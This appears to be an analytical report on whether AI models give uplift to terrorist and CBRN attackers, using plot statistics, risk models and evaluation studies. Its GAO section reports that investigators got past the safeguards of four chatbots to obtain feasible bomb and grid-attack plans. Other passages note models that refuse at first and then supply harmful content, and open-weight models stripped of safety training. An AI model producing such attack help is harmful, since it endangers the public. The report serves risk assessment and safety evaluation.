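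Young suspects also seem more likely to look online for advice about weapons and targets, which helps police find them. Getting help from an experienced person carries a similar risk of being found. Twenty of the 73 stopped plots involved contact with an online recruiter who coached supporters in how to attack. Because all of these plots failed, they can't show whether coaching improved anyone's chances, but it clearly didn't keep those plotters hidden.

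Simple attacks are harder to detect. Sixteen of the 21 completed attacks in the same period were stabbings, although knives made up less than a quarter of the weapons in the stopped plots. Bombs made up slightly more than a quarter of those weapons, but at most five of the completed attacks involved one. Some of the stopped plotters had probably only talked about a bomb and would have ended up using a knife, so the contrast exaggerates how much the choice of weapon affected whether a plot was stopped.

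Patient attackers who work alone are the exception. Kaczynski avoided arrest for almost 18 years, and the police did not stop Breivik before the Oslo bombing. Neither depended on accomplices who might have talked.

Advice on avoiding surveillance already exists, and Islamic State supporters have been publishing more of it. Such advice might help a careful plotter, but many of the arrested teenagers gave themselves away by posting propaganda in public, which they could have recognized as risky without expert help.

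### Organization

An organization can supply teachers, money, materials and a safe place to practice, so its effect is hard to separate from the other five. Groups carried out the attacks of September 11, Madrid and Paris, and plots with trained or experienced members caused more than half of the deaths in Simcox's data. Organizations can also learn from failure over many years, while a lone bomber who dies or goes to prison after his first attempt cannot try again. RAND examined how five terrorist groups learned and innovated, including the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland, which improved its bombs under pressure from the British authorities.

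Researchers disagree about whether the organization matters in itself or mainly because it provides training. Lohmann summarizes two of them. Jeffrey Bale studied two European cases and thought that closeness to a group such as al-Qaeda made a cell more effective by giving it knowledge, training and resources. Marc Sageman used a larger dataset of plots in the West and found that more training made success more likely but closeness to al-Qaeda did not. Lohmann's own cases can't separate the two effects, because all five of her serious bomb plots involved both training and close ties to experienced jihadists.

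Belonging to a group also has drawbacks. *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy, Final Report* (2008), the full account of Kenney's fieldwork, describes how conspirators who keep their cells separate for safety also keep beginners away from experienced members. In conspiracies without such separation, the people who choose the target and build the bombs often also carry out the attack, so nobody specializes. Even the Madrid bombers were so careless that investigators quickly tracked them down, which prevented further attacks and kept them from passing on what they had learned.

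Groups also attract attention, which may be why the plots Simcox studied were less likely to cause casualties when they involved trained or experienced members. Organization seems to make the few successful plots much deadlier, but to do little to help the average plot succeed. Advice could replace some of an organization's planning, but not its money, safe houses or extra people.

### Why attackers choose simple weapons

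Given these obstacles, a simple weapon is usually the sensible choice. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman listed nine qualities that make a weapon attractive to terrorists, using the acronym MURDEROUS: multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe. Audrey Cronin, the historian of dynamite and terrorism, later proposed ten for technology in general, including cheap, simple to use, concealable, effective and commercially available. Most of these 19 qualities concern whether an ordinary person can get a weapon, carry it unnoticed and trust it to work, and only a few concern how much damage it can do.

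Nobody has tested either list. Both fit the evidence well, but they might fit almost any evidence. A knife scores highly on nearly everything except destructiveness, a truck bomb is destructive but difficult in most other ways, and attackers have used both. The lists don't weight the qualities, so they can't predict which weapon a particular person will choose. In a fair test, independent judges would score a range of weapons before anyone compared the scores with what attackers used.

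If the lists are roughly right, making a complicated weapon easier to build may change less than it seems, because the weapon might still be unreliable, hard to obtain and likely to attract the police. An attacker who has a truck would have to believe that a bomb was worth the extra risk. Some do, including the New Orleans attacker, although his bombs killed no one.

### Was Oklahoma City deadlier because of better information?

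Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, thinks many failures come from technical incompetence and poor logistics, which better information could fix. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026), he compares the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people, with the Boston Marathon bombing, which he says killed five, and concludes that "superior access to information led to a much deadlier result." The Boston explosions killed three people, and his figure presumably includes two police officers who died as a result of the manhunt.

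But the Boston bombers had better access to information. Few Americans were online in 1995, and Timothy McVeigh, the main Oklahoma City bomber, relied on printed manuals and what other people had taught him. By 2013, the brothers in Boston could have found the same manuals and much more online in an evening. If access to information explained the death tolls, Boston should have been the deadlier attack.

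Brobst himself mentions two other differences. One is McVeigh's military training, which a chatbot can't reproduce. It's unclear how much this mattered, because McVeigh had been a gunner on an armored vehicle and the army may have taught him little about building bombs. The other is size. The Boston bombs fitted into backpacks, while the Oklahoma City bomb weighed thousands of pounds and filled much of a truck. A bomb that large takes far more material, somewhere to store it and a vehicle to carry it.

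It also takes time and money. Prosecutors dated the Oklahoma City conspiracy to September 1994, seven months before the attack, and said a robbery helped pay for it. In the Boston case, prosecutors listed purchases that began about two months before the marathon. McVeigh and his accomplice also bought in bulk when sellers had less reason to be suspicious.

The targets differed as well. Much of the federal building in Oklahoma City collapsed, which killed most of the victims. The Boston bombs exploded in the open, close to medical teams who were already waiting for the runners. In Oslo, Breivik also parked a large vehicle bomb outside a government building, and he could draw on 16 more years of published information than McVeigh. His bomb was smaller than McVeigh's and killed eight people, and the building stayed standing.

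Brobst also attributes the difference more broadly to "knowledge, planning, and logistics", which is easier to defend. McVeigh needed to know things that the brothers' magazine article didn't cover, and ignorance may be one reason they built something smaller. They may equally have wanted bombs they could carry into a crowd. The two attacks differ in almost every respect, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from knowledge.

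His second comparison has the same problem. He contrasts the 2015 shooting in San Bernardino, California, which killed 14 people, with the Paris attacks that year, which killed 130. A married couple carried out the San Bernardino shooting, while the Islamic State organized the team that attacked Paris, and several of its members had been to Syria. Better information might have helped the couple, whose bombs failed to explode, but it would not have given them eight more attackers.

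### How the six obstacles compare

The ratings below are judgments. "Advice" means accurate and patient technical help from a distance, without money, materials or encouragement.

| Bottleneck | Evidence that it stopped attackers | Could advice alone ease it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Strong. Few people attack even with weapons that anyone can get. | Hardly, though it might keep a discouraged plotter going. |
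| Written knowledge | Weak. Attacks did not surge when instructions spread, but nobody has counted the people whom bad instructions defeated. | Yes, but most of the information was already public. |
| Practical skill | Moderate. Trained plotters got further, but some still failed and some self-taught bombers killed. | Partly. How far is the main uncertainty. |
| Materials | Strong for nuclear weapons, moderate for ordinary bombs. | Only a little. |
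| Secrecy | Strong. Police stop most known plots, usually before an attack. | Partly, for careful plotters. Seeking advice can also expose them. |
| Organization | Moderate. Groups carried out many of the deadliest attacks, but they also attract the police. | Partly. It could help with planning but not with money or people. |

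## How can past success rates be used to test an uplift claim?

If one known bomb plot in ten succeeds, AI can make plots at most ten times as successful, and only by removing every obstacle at once. Most uplift claims concern a single obstacle, such as technical ignorance, so the record can usually set a tighter limit. Calculating that limit requires estimating how many attackers each obstacle has stopped.

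### A model of an attack in steps

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a shorter form of the risk formula from Murray and colleagues:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of passing every step × harm per success*

Expected harm is a long-run average. A type of attack that kills 100 people once every 50 years has an expected harm of two deaths a year, although it kills nobody in most years.

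The chance of passing every step is itself a product. An attacker has to get through each step in turn, and the chance for each step applies only to people who have passed the earlier ones. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Step | Chance of passing | Headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Getting materials | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Making a weapon that works | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Staying undetected | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Delivering the attack | 0.6 | 1.7 |
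| All four | 0.036 | 27.8 |

Multiplying the four chances gives 0.036, so 3.6 percent of attempts succeed. Suppose a chatbot doubles the chance of making a weapon that works, from 0.3 to 0.6, which doubles overall success to 7.2 percent. But the plotters' chat records may also help the police. If those records cut the chance of staying undetected from 0.4 to 0.3, overall success is 5.4 percent, an increase of half over the original rate. An experiment that tested only whether the weapons worked would find a doubling and so overstate the increase in successful attacks.

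A step's headroom is the largest factor by which overall success could rise if that step became certain to succeed. It equals one divided by the step's current chance of success. In the example, perfect help with materials could double the overall success rate, and perfect help with the weapon could multiply it by 3.3. Real help would usually fall well short of these limits, though help that also affected another step could exceed them.

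Benda and Doctor's American bomb cases allow a rough version of this test with two steps, a 0.2 chance of getting past the police and a 0.55 chance of succeeding after that. Avoiding detection every time would therefore make plots five times as successful, while getting everything else right would make them 1.8 times as successful. On these figures, an adviser who made every plot work technically but didn't help plotters avoid the police would raise the success rate from 11 percent to 20 percent. Anyone who claims that better instructions will make such plots five times as successful has to explain how the instructions would also help plotters avoid detection.

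Among Jordan's European incidents, which are judged by a stricter definition of success, only three of the 22 that nobody disrupted succeeded. Better performance by the plotters could therefore have raised that success rate at most about sevenfold.

In *Modelling improvised explosive device attacks in the West*, Grant and Stewart (2017) used a START terrorism database to estimate that bombers' "operational effectiveness" was about 7 percent. If that is roughly their chance of success, the headroom for all steps together is about fourteenfold. They also estimated that countermeasures reduced the risk by only 22 percent. Removing every countermeasure would therefore raise the risk by 28 percent, far less than the fivefold headroom in Benda and Doctor's cases. One likely reason for the gap is that a database of attacks leaves out most of the plots that police stop early.

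None of these datasets includes many people who gave up. If ten people gave up for every case that Benda and Doctor found, persistence would have a headroom of 11, more than twice the headroom for avoiding the police.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organization GovAI, estimated how long would-be attackers persist. He used past plots and a survey of experts and forecasters, and checked the result against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. Of the people willing to spend a month on a biological weapon, he estimated that about 32 percent would spend three months and 8 percent a year. If a project took a year, persistence would have a headroom of about 12. A patient and encouraging adviser could therefore help a lot, but the estimate is mostly judgment, and the people who quit early may also be the least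 likely to pass the later steps.

### When steps are linked or more people try

Multiplying the chances is valid even if the steps depend on one another, as Anterola and colleagues explain, because each chance is conditional on the earlier steps. But AI can change who reaches the later steps. In the invented example, the people who pass the weapon stage only with the chatbot's help might be clumsier than those who managed alone, with a 0.1 chance of staying undetected instead of 0.4. Overall success would then rise from 3.6 percent to 4.5 percent, not 7.2 percent.

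Links between steps can also increase the effect. Someone who gets the work right sooner may need less practice and make fewer suspicious purchases. If that raised the chance of staying undetected from 0.4 to 0.5, doubling the success rate of the weapon step would bring overall success to 9 percent.

Modest help with every step can raise overall success as much as large help with one step. Raising each of the four chances by a fifth takes overall success to about 7.5 percent, slightly higher than if only the chance of success at the weapon step were doubled. Many experts whom Righetti interviewed compared the defenses against biological attacks to slices of Swiss cheese, and removing several slices can have a multiplied effect. A study that tests one kind of help at a time would miss this combined effect.

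Help with one route of attack is less valuable when attackers have another. Anterola and colleagues give the example of a hacker who can enter a network by tricking an employee or through a software flaw. If two independent routes each work 30 percent of the time, 51 percent of attackers who try both get through. Doubling the success rate of one route raises that to 72 percent, a gain of about two fifths, because some of the attackers it helps would have got through by the other route.

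Headroom does not limit the number of attempts. In the example, a 50 percent increase in attempts would add as much expected harm as a rise in the success rate from 3.6 to 5.4 percent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) considers more attacks, a higher chance of success, and "target uplift", the ability to attack larger or better defended victims. Target uplift mostly affects the harm per success.

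People who try because of AI may be less capable than those who were already trying, but there could be many more of them. *Who Should We Fear More*, a paper that models biological risk as a chain of steps, finds that when the chain is long, a powerful attacker is the most likely culprit, even though weak attackers are far more numerous. As the chain gets shorter, weak attackers quickly become the more likely culprits. Suppose an expert passes each step with a chance of 0.8 and an amateur with a chance of 0.3, and there are 20 amateurs for every expert. With four steps, the expected number of successes is 0.41 for the expert and 0.16 for the 20 amateurs combined. With two steps, the figures are 0.64 and 1.8. AI that removed steps would therefore change who carries out attacks as well as how many succeed.

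Righetti used a similar model to turn a test result into an estimate of risk. He imagined a trial in which AI enabled an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work for a dangerous virus, and assumed that AI could also help them plan an attack. In his model, the number of people capable of an attack rose elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. His estimate of the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic rose less, about sevenfold, from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent, partly because he thought the newly capable people were less likely to try than trained biologists.

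Righetti's estimates were very uncertain, with a 90 percent range for the yearly chance of 0.02 to 1.4 percent before the change and 0.15 to 13 percent after it. No lone attacker has ever caused such an epidemic, so the model had no past successes to start from. Anterola and colleagues faced the same problem with biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical threshold.

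### The Amazon and Nemesys Insights study

In a July 2026 study, Gupta and colleagues combined a controlled experiment with a historical baseline. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets a danger threshold for models that could guide people in making and using CBRN weapons. The researchers split that threshold into separate tests of whether a model gave expert-level instruction, whether the instruction was interactive, whether it provided "material uplift" beyond public sources, and whether the resulting plans were reliable.

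More than 2,000 people registered. The researchers vetted them and obtained plans from 527 usable teams of non-experts, each apparently just one person. Most teams played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to harm at least 100 people at a public event. The nuclear teams played a smuggler with $75,000 who had to obtain material for one weapon and take it abroad.

In each domain, one group wrote a plan using only the internet and revised it with the model on a second day. Another group had only the internet, and a third used the model from the start. Each plan's score combined four to six evaluations from technical experts and specialists in terrorism or policing. To keep the grading blind, staff removed remarks that would have revealed the model's help.

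Material uplift required a gain on at least one measure of plan quality that was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, after a correction for testing many measures, and was at least a tenth of the measure's range (one point on a scale from 0 to 10). Both conditions had to hold for plans written from scratch with the model and for plans revised with it.

| Domain | Teams (revised with model / internet only / model from start) | Material uplift | Plans with expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivery (threshold) | Estimated chance of mass casualties (threshold) |
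|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 45 / 47 / 45 | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | 45 / 45 / 49 | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | 43 / 42 / 35 | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | 45 / 44 / 46 | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

Only radiological plans met the rule. The clearest gains were in the technical quality of radiological plans written from scratch. Revising chemical plans with the model improved some operational parts but not the science. The model easily passed the tests for expert-level and interactive instruction in every domain. Chemical and radiological plans had almost the same share of expert-level instruction, despite their different uplift results.

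The three negative results do not rule out smaller effects. A real gain equal to 8 percent of a scale would fail the rule no matter how many people took part, and the correction for multiple tests makes moderate gains harder to confirm. A company deciding whether to release a model might reasonably ignore a gain that small on one measure, but small gains at several steps multiply, so the rule could miss a combined effect that matters.

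The revision test also lacks a proper control, because no group revised its plan with the internet alone. The teams that revised their plans had both the model and a second four-hour session, so some of the improvement could have come from extra time and a fresh look. A false positive is still less likely than this flaw suggests, because plans written from scratch with the model also had to beat those written without it.

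The group sizes in the table add up to 531, four more than the stated 527. The paper does not explain the difference, but it is too small to affect the findings. The number of graders does not match either. The study lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, which makes 78, but gives a total of 67. The likely explanation is that the radiological and nuclear technical experts were largely the same people, as the study notes. Counting those 11 once gives 67.

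An earlier Amazon report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), appears to describe the same experiment. Its Nemesys study has the same pattern of results, and Gupta and Mohanty worked on both papers. Its figure of "nearly 800 participants" matches neither the 527 teams nor those teams and the 67 experts combined, but it may include people whose plans the researchers could not use.

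Krishna and colleagues say that Amazon responded to the radiological finding with stronger filters and monitoring. Gupta and colleagues say that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they tested it again. The table therefore shows the uplift from a version before those changes.

### How the study used real attempts

The thresholds in brackets in the table come from the record of real attempts. To judge whether a plan was reliable, the researchers looked at how often similar attempts had succeeded. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, they used START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, which records 517 ideologically motivated attacks, failed attempts and plots since 1990. START built the database because most discussion of CBRN terrorism relied on a few famous cases or on speculation, according to its *Violent Non-State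 Actor CBRN Data Portal*.

The database had 387 chemical plots in which someone apparently intended to release an agent. The plotters used an agent in 214 of them (55 percent), and 11 plots (3 percent) caused at least 100 casualties. The researchers used those percentages as the chemical thresholds. Of 89 biological plots, 23 (26 percent) led to the use of an agent. None caused 100 casualties, so the researchers based the mass-casualty threshold of 4 percent on the four plots that caused at least ten. Only three of 42 radiological plots (7 percent) led to use. One caused 50 casualties, and the researchers based the mass-casualty threshold of 2 percent on that case.

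The nuclear threshold came from another START dataset, which covers 23 known thefts or similar losses of high-threat material. The authorities recovered the material in 19 cases, leaving a possible success rate of 17 percent.

The researchers then compared each threshold with the experts' average estimate for plans made with the model's help, using the lower of the technical and operational averages. Radiological plans exceeded both thresholds, chemical plans exceeded only the mass-casualty threshold, and biological and nuclear plans exceeded neither.

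Checking expert opinion against the record is a good idea, but this comparison is weak. It compares experts' guesses about plans that nobody carried out with the success rate of known attempts. The two can differ for many reasons unrelated to AI.

The reliability test's most basic problem is that it has no control group. It uses only plans that the model helped with. If the experts graded generously, plans written with the internet alone might also have exceeded the radiological thresholds, and the test would then show nothing about the model. The test for material uplift avoids this problem because it compares plans written with and without the model, and generous grading by the same experts should affect both.

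The experts' estimates seem too high when compared with past plots. They gave the radiological plans a 21 percent chance of causing mass casualties. At that rate, about nine of the 42 past plots would have harmed at least 100 people, but none did. Technical experts also rated the chances of delivery and mass casualties almost equally, at 23 and 21 percent for radiological plans and 11 percent each for chemical ones. This implies that nearly every weapon that reached its target would cause mass casualties, but only 11 of the 214 past chemical plots in which an agent was used (5 percent) did so. The radiological scenario counted exposing 100 people to dangerous radiation as a success, which is easier to achieve than 100 recorded casualties and may account for part of the gap.

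The instructions to graders also favored high estimates. Participants had only hours to write, so the experts were to forgive brief notes if they thought the author could have added detail with more time. This is a sensible way to grade a plan, but it means the estimate partly reflects a more detailed plan than the one the author wrote.

Experts also disagreed widely. For biological plans, technical experts put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6 percent, while operational experts put it at about 20 percent. The study used the lower figure, which kept the biological result below its 4 percent threshold, whereas the higher figure would have put the result far above it.

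Expert forecasts of CBRN terrorism do not have a strong track record. Righetti cites a 2005 survey in which experts gave a 50 percent chance of a CBRN attack within five years, and two analyses of nuclear terrorism that used similar models but reached vastly different conclusions. Even the 2005 forecast is difficult to score, because the wave of CBRN attacks that al-Qaeda in Iraq carried out in 2007 may not be what the experts had in mind.

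The thresholds are also odd because they are lower for weapons that people have usually failed with. A plan for such a weapon can pass the reliability test even though it would probably fail. An 11 percent chance of delivery was far too low to pass in the chemical domain, but would have passed in the radiological one. Exceeding a 7 percent success rate is some evidence that a plan is better than past attempts, but most people would not consider that enough to call it reliable.

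### Who is in the record?

The people in the record differ from the lone beginners in the study. *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) describes POICN's successor, which covers 593 events from 1990 to 2024, including 284 attacks or attempted attacks. Individuals were responsible for only 14 percent of the events, and at least 43 percent of the attacks took place amid an active insurgency. An insurgent group may have money, territory and years to practice, so its success rate is a poor standard for someone working alone with $7,500.

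The share of events that reached an attack also varied widely with the ideology behind them. It was 35 percent for Islamists (70 of 199), 9 percent for right-wing extremists (2 of 22) and 100 percent for anti-abortion extremists (22 of 22). A researcher could therefore get very different thresholds by choosing different groups of past attackers.

The event database covers mainly ideological attackers, so it leaves out some of the most relevant cases. Binder found 12 individuals whose plots each killed five or more people, 203 in all. All 12 had a criminal motive, and only one was known to have an advanced education. These people resemble the study's lone attacker more than an insurgent group does. START began collecting criminal events in a separate database only recently, and that database is still small, with 71 events.

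People who quietly gave up are mostly missing from these records, as they are from the lists of bomb plots, which makes the recorded success rates too high. Another problem is that the nuclear threshold starts with people who already had the material, whereas the study's teams still had to plan how to get it. But a smuggler who was never caught may have left no record, which would make the rate too low.

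The numbers for radiological weapons are also tiny. With three successes in 42 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 19.5 percent. The experts' 23 percent is above that range, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The mass-casualty threshold rests on much less evidence, a single case that caused half the required number of casualties.

Some CBRN plotters switch weapons, as some bombers do. Binder reports that plotters are known to have abandoned 32 CBRN plots, 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons.

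It would be better to have the same experts also grade descriptions of real past plots, mixed in with the new plans and with the outcomes hidden. If they gave an average 20 percent chance of success to past plots of which only 7 percent had succeeded, researchers would know to scale the experts' other estimates down. Researchers could also use only the ratio from the experiment. Suppose experts gave a 15 percent chance to plans written with the internet and 22.5 percent to those written with the model. Applying that increase of half to a historical rate of 7 percent gives 10.5 percent. The calculation assumes that a better plan improves the odds of a real attack in the same proportion, which is doubtful, but it doesn't depend on experts getting the absolute level right.

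### How soon would real attacks show a change?

Watching for an increase in successful attacks is a poor substitute for the estimates because such attacks are so rare. Simcox counted six bomb plots that caused casualties in Europe in about three and a half years. If six is the true average for a period of that length, chance alone will still produce four in some periods and nine in others.

The Poisson distribution describes how such counts vary if the events are rare and independent. With an average of six, the chance of seeing ten or more is about 8 percent, and the chance of 11 or more is about 4 percent. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level, which checks only for increases and allows at most one false alarm in 20, therefore requires at least 11 successes to indicate a rise.

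| True change in successful attacks | Expected number | Chance of seeing 11 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4% |
| Up by half | 9 | 29% |
| Doubled | 12 | 65% |
| Tripled | 18 | 97% |

After more than three years of watching, a doubling of the success rate would still go unnoticed about a third of the time. A 50 percent rise would go unnoticed 71 percent of the time. The success rate rose by that much in the invented example, where the chatbot doubled the chance of making a working weapon but chat records helped the police. Even if AI gave plotters a great deal of technical help, a count of successful attacks would probably show nothing unusual.

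If AI had tripled the number of successful bombings, we would almost certainly see it in the count. A few years without a clear increase are therefore good evidence that AI has not yet had a large effect, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

Even these chances are optimistic, because researchers would not know the true average and would have to compare one small count with another. If one period had six successes, a later period would need at least 15 for the increase to be significant at the 5 percent level, so 12 would not be enough.

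Attacks also come in clusters. Binder traces most of the peaks in CBRN attacks to particular groups, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s and the Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. If bombings cluster enough to double the variance in the number of successes, a period with 11 or more successes would occur by chance about 10 percent of the time instead of 4 percent. The test's threshold would then have to rise to 13 successes, and its chance of detecting a real doubling in successes would fall from 65 percent to 42 percent.

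Waiting longer improves the test only slowly. Over two periods, about seven years in total, the simple Poisson test would detect a doubling 87 percent of the time and a 50 percent increase 44 percent of the time. Detecting a 50 percent increase about 80 percent of the time would take around 17 years. By then the AI models, the police and the attackers' motives would all have changed.

Researchers could learn faster by counting an outcome more common than successful attacks, such as whether plotters had a working device when police arrived. This count would include plots that never became attacks. If an outcome were five times as common as a successful bombing, the same test would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a 50 percent increase in three and a half years instead of 17. Counting working devices would also measure more directly what technical advice is supposed to change, because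 the count depends less on whether the attacker later reached a crowd.

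## What do controlled tests show about AI help?

Beginners who use AI answer difficult technical questions much better than beginners who only search the web. In the largest trial of hands-on laboratory work, however, AI users were no more likely to finish the main task. Both results come from biology and from models available in mid-2025, so applying them to guns and bombs, or to current models, needs justification.

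### Grading what the models write

In the simplest tests, researchers only grade a model's replies. For *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with almost 2,500 requests drawn from real terrorist uses of AI. Each request was a single question with no follow-up.

The models refused outright 57 percent of the time. The group judged that about a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. Since outright refusals can't be usable, roughly three quarters of the remaining responses were. In 15 percent of all responses, the model began by refusing but then supplied the content, so judging responses by their opening words would make the models look safer than they were.

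Models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about blades, improvised chemical weapons, and getting a gun. The low rate for blades probably matters least, since people who attack with knives seldom need technical help. Help with getting a gun could matter more than help with making one, because most people who carry home-made guns bought them rather than made them. The low rate for chemical weapons is the most worrying. Past plotters who used a chemical agent rarely caused mass casualties, and if bad technique was the reason, AI help could make such attacks much deadlier.

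The claim of uplift depends on the comparison with a web search, and Tech Against Terrorism's announcement doesn't explain how the group decided what a search would easily find. An expert who knows the right terms will find things that a beginner would miss, so a baseline set by an expert understates the uplift for a beginner. A grader who doesn't search at all may credit the model with something that appears on the first page of results. The time allowed for searching also matters. A better test would give beginners the same questions and a search engine, then grade their answers alongside the models'.

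The test is also more reliable for describing models in general than for ranking them. Falcon3 and Anthropic's Claude ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind, while two Mistral models were among the four worst. If the group divided its requests evenly, each model answered only about 90. With so few responses, a model that gave usable help a third of the time could have a true rate between about 24 and 44 percent, so small differences in rank mean little.

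The other two models at the bottom were open-weight models whose safety training somebody had removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. Leaving them out would raise the average refusal rate only from 57 to about 61 percent, so they don't explain the overall result. But an attacker can choose which model to use and has no reason to choose an average one. A developer's own figures also may not show how an open-weight model behaves after someone downloads and changes it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for instance, reports that Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests, but that rate describes the model as Reflection released it.

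Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor because it used only English, asked single questions and covered 26 of the 151 uses it has identified. That is a reasonable claim about what models will write, since a conversation would probably draw out more than a single question does. But nobody tried to act on the answers, so the results don't establish a minimum for what attackers can do.

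### The GAO investigation

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, studied fewer models in much more depth. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, describes how staff secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. Two produced information for a home-made bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced information for attacks on the electricity grid. Each generated a plan with targets and methods in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards responded at some point, but GAO's staff got past them each time.

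GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The experts confirmed that the bombs would detonate and that the grid attacks would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). This is stronger evidence than a grade for a single answer, because the advice had to fit together into a whole plan. But GAO would have learned of a serious mistake in a plan from its interviews. A lone beginner can't consult a panel of experts, so he might discover the mistake only while building the bomb.

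One company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's requests with the agency. FedScoop reports that, by the company's count, a third received harmless answers, another third were refused, and others received responses that steered the user toward something less harmful. GAO still got the information it wanted. A model can therefore block or deflect most of a person's harmful requests and still help them put together a plan, so an average refusal rate is a poor guide to what a persistent user can get.

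The investigation can't show which platform is most dangerous. GAO tested each platform on only one of the two scenarios, assigned at random, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). Anthropic objected to the comparison between models, and all four companies told GAO that their products had improved since the spring.

GAO says the platforms combined existing information into workable plans within hours "rather than weeks or months". If that's right, AI could make a big difference for people who would otherwise lose interest. But the summary of the investigation doesn't mention a comparison team that planned the same attacks with a search engine, so the "weeks or months" figure appears to be an estimate. Planning also may not be the slowest part, since attackers such as the Oklahoma City bombers had to find money and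 materials too.

### People answering questions

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that most public studies of human users have also used written exercises rather than practical work. In 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study of whether language models helped people plan biological attacks or find the information for them. Neither found a statistically significant gain. The models tested were much weaker than today's, so those results are now mainly of historical interest.

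In 2025, Anthropic ran trials with novices as it evaluated Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and found notable uplift in tasks about acquiring biological weapons, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. The finding went against Anthropic's interest in showing that its own product is safe. Sample size is a bigger weakness than this conflict of interest. Zhang and colleagues complain that earlier uplift studies used extremely small samples, in some cases eight to ten people, and usually tested one model at a time.

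In their own study, 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology tasks. Some were multiple-choice questions, and others involved programming or long problems that took up to 13 hours. With AI, the novices could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Without it, they could use the internet with AI search features turned off.

The novices were "4.16 times more accurate" with AI (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, so reading it as a ratio of scores slightly exaggerates the difference. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, an increase of roughly three and a half times. This is a large gain, but the novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

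On a virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without it, while experts who had only the internet scored 22 percent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have done better with more time.

Ten people without a science or engineering background did all the written and multiple-choice work, which made up six of the eight task sets. Each alternated between working with and without AI, so differences in ability can't explain the gain. But ten people are too few to show how much the benefit varies between users, and some had experience testing AI models.

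In one task set, a long virology problem, novices did no better with AI, scoring 53 percent with it and 58 percent without it. Both groups had received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, because nobody had to search for the right source. The result is only suggestive, because some models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions. If their explanation is right, AI may also give attackers less advantage with guns and bombs, for which equivalent sources have circulated for decades.

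The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 percent, while novices with access to AI scored 25 percent. Some novices presumably asked poor questions or rejected correct answers. A test of a model's answers can therefore badly overestimate what its users will achieve, even when the task is entirely on paper.

The study also has some evidence on how AI helped. Responses written with AI were 37 percentage points more likely to include the correction of a major error, as judged by an AI system that didn't know which group each response came from. AI made no clear difference to how often participants did independent research. Only 12 percent of the participants named error detection as the most useful kind of help, so they may not have noticed what was helping them. This suggests that chatbots help more by correcting mistakes,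 as a coach would, than by supplying information. It remains unclear whether they can also catch mistakes that people make only when working with their hands.

Participants were overconfident with or without AI. When they said they were 100 percent confident, they scored about 45 percent with AI and 35 percent without it. Such overconfidence is harmless in a quiz, but it could easily kill a bomb maker.

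### People in a laboratory

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory tried to measure how much AI helps beginners with hands-on biology work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports that ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a harmless three-day exercise in getting bacteria to produce a protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favor about a quarter of the time.

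The totals after a second attempt are unclear, because the paper gives three of five for the internet group but its account of the separate attempts adds up to two. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. The researchers' observations are more useful than the totals. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound kept telling volunteers to press a red button that their machines didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to fix this, but o1's answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

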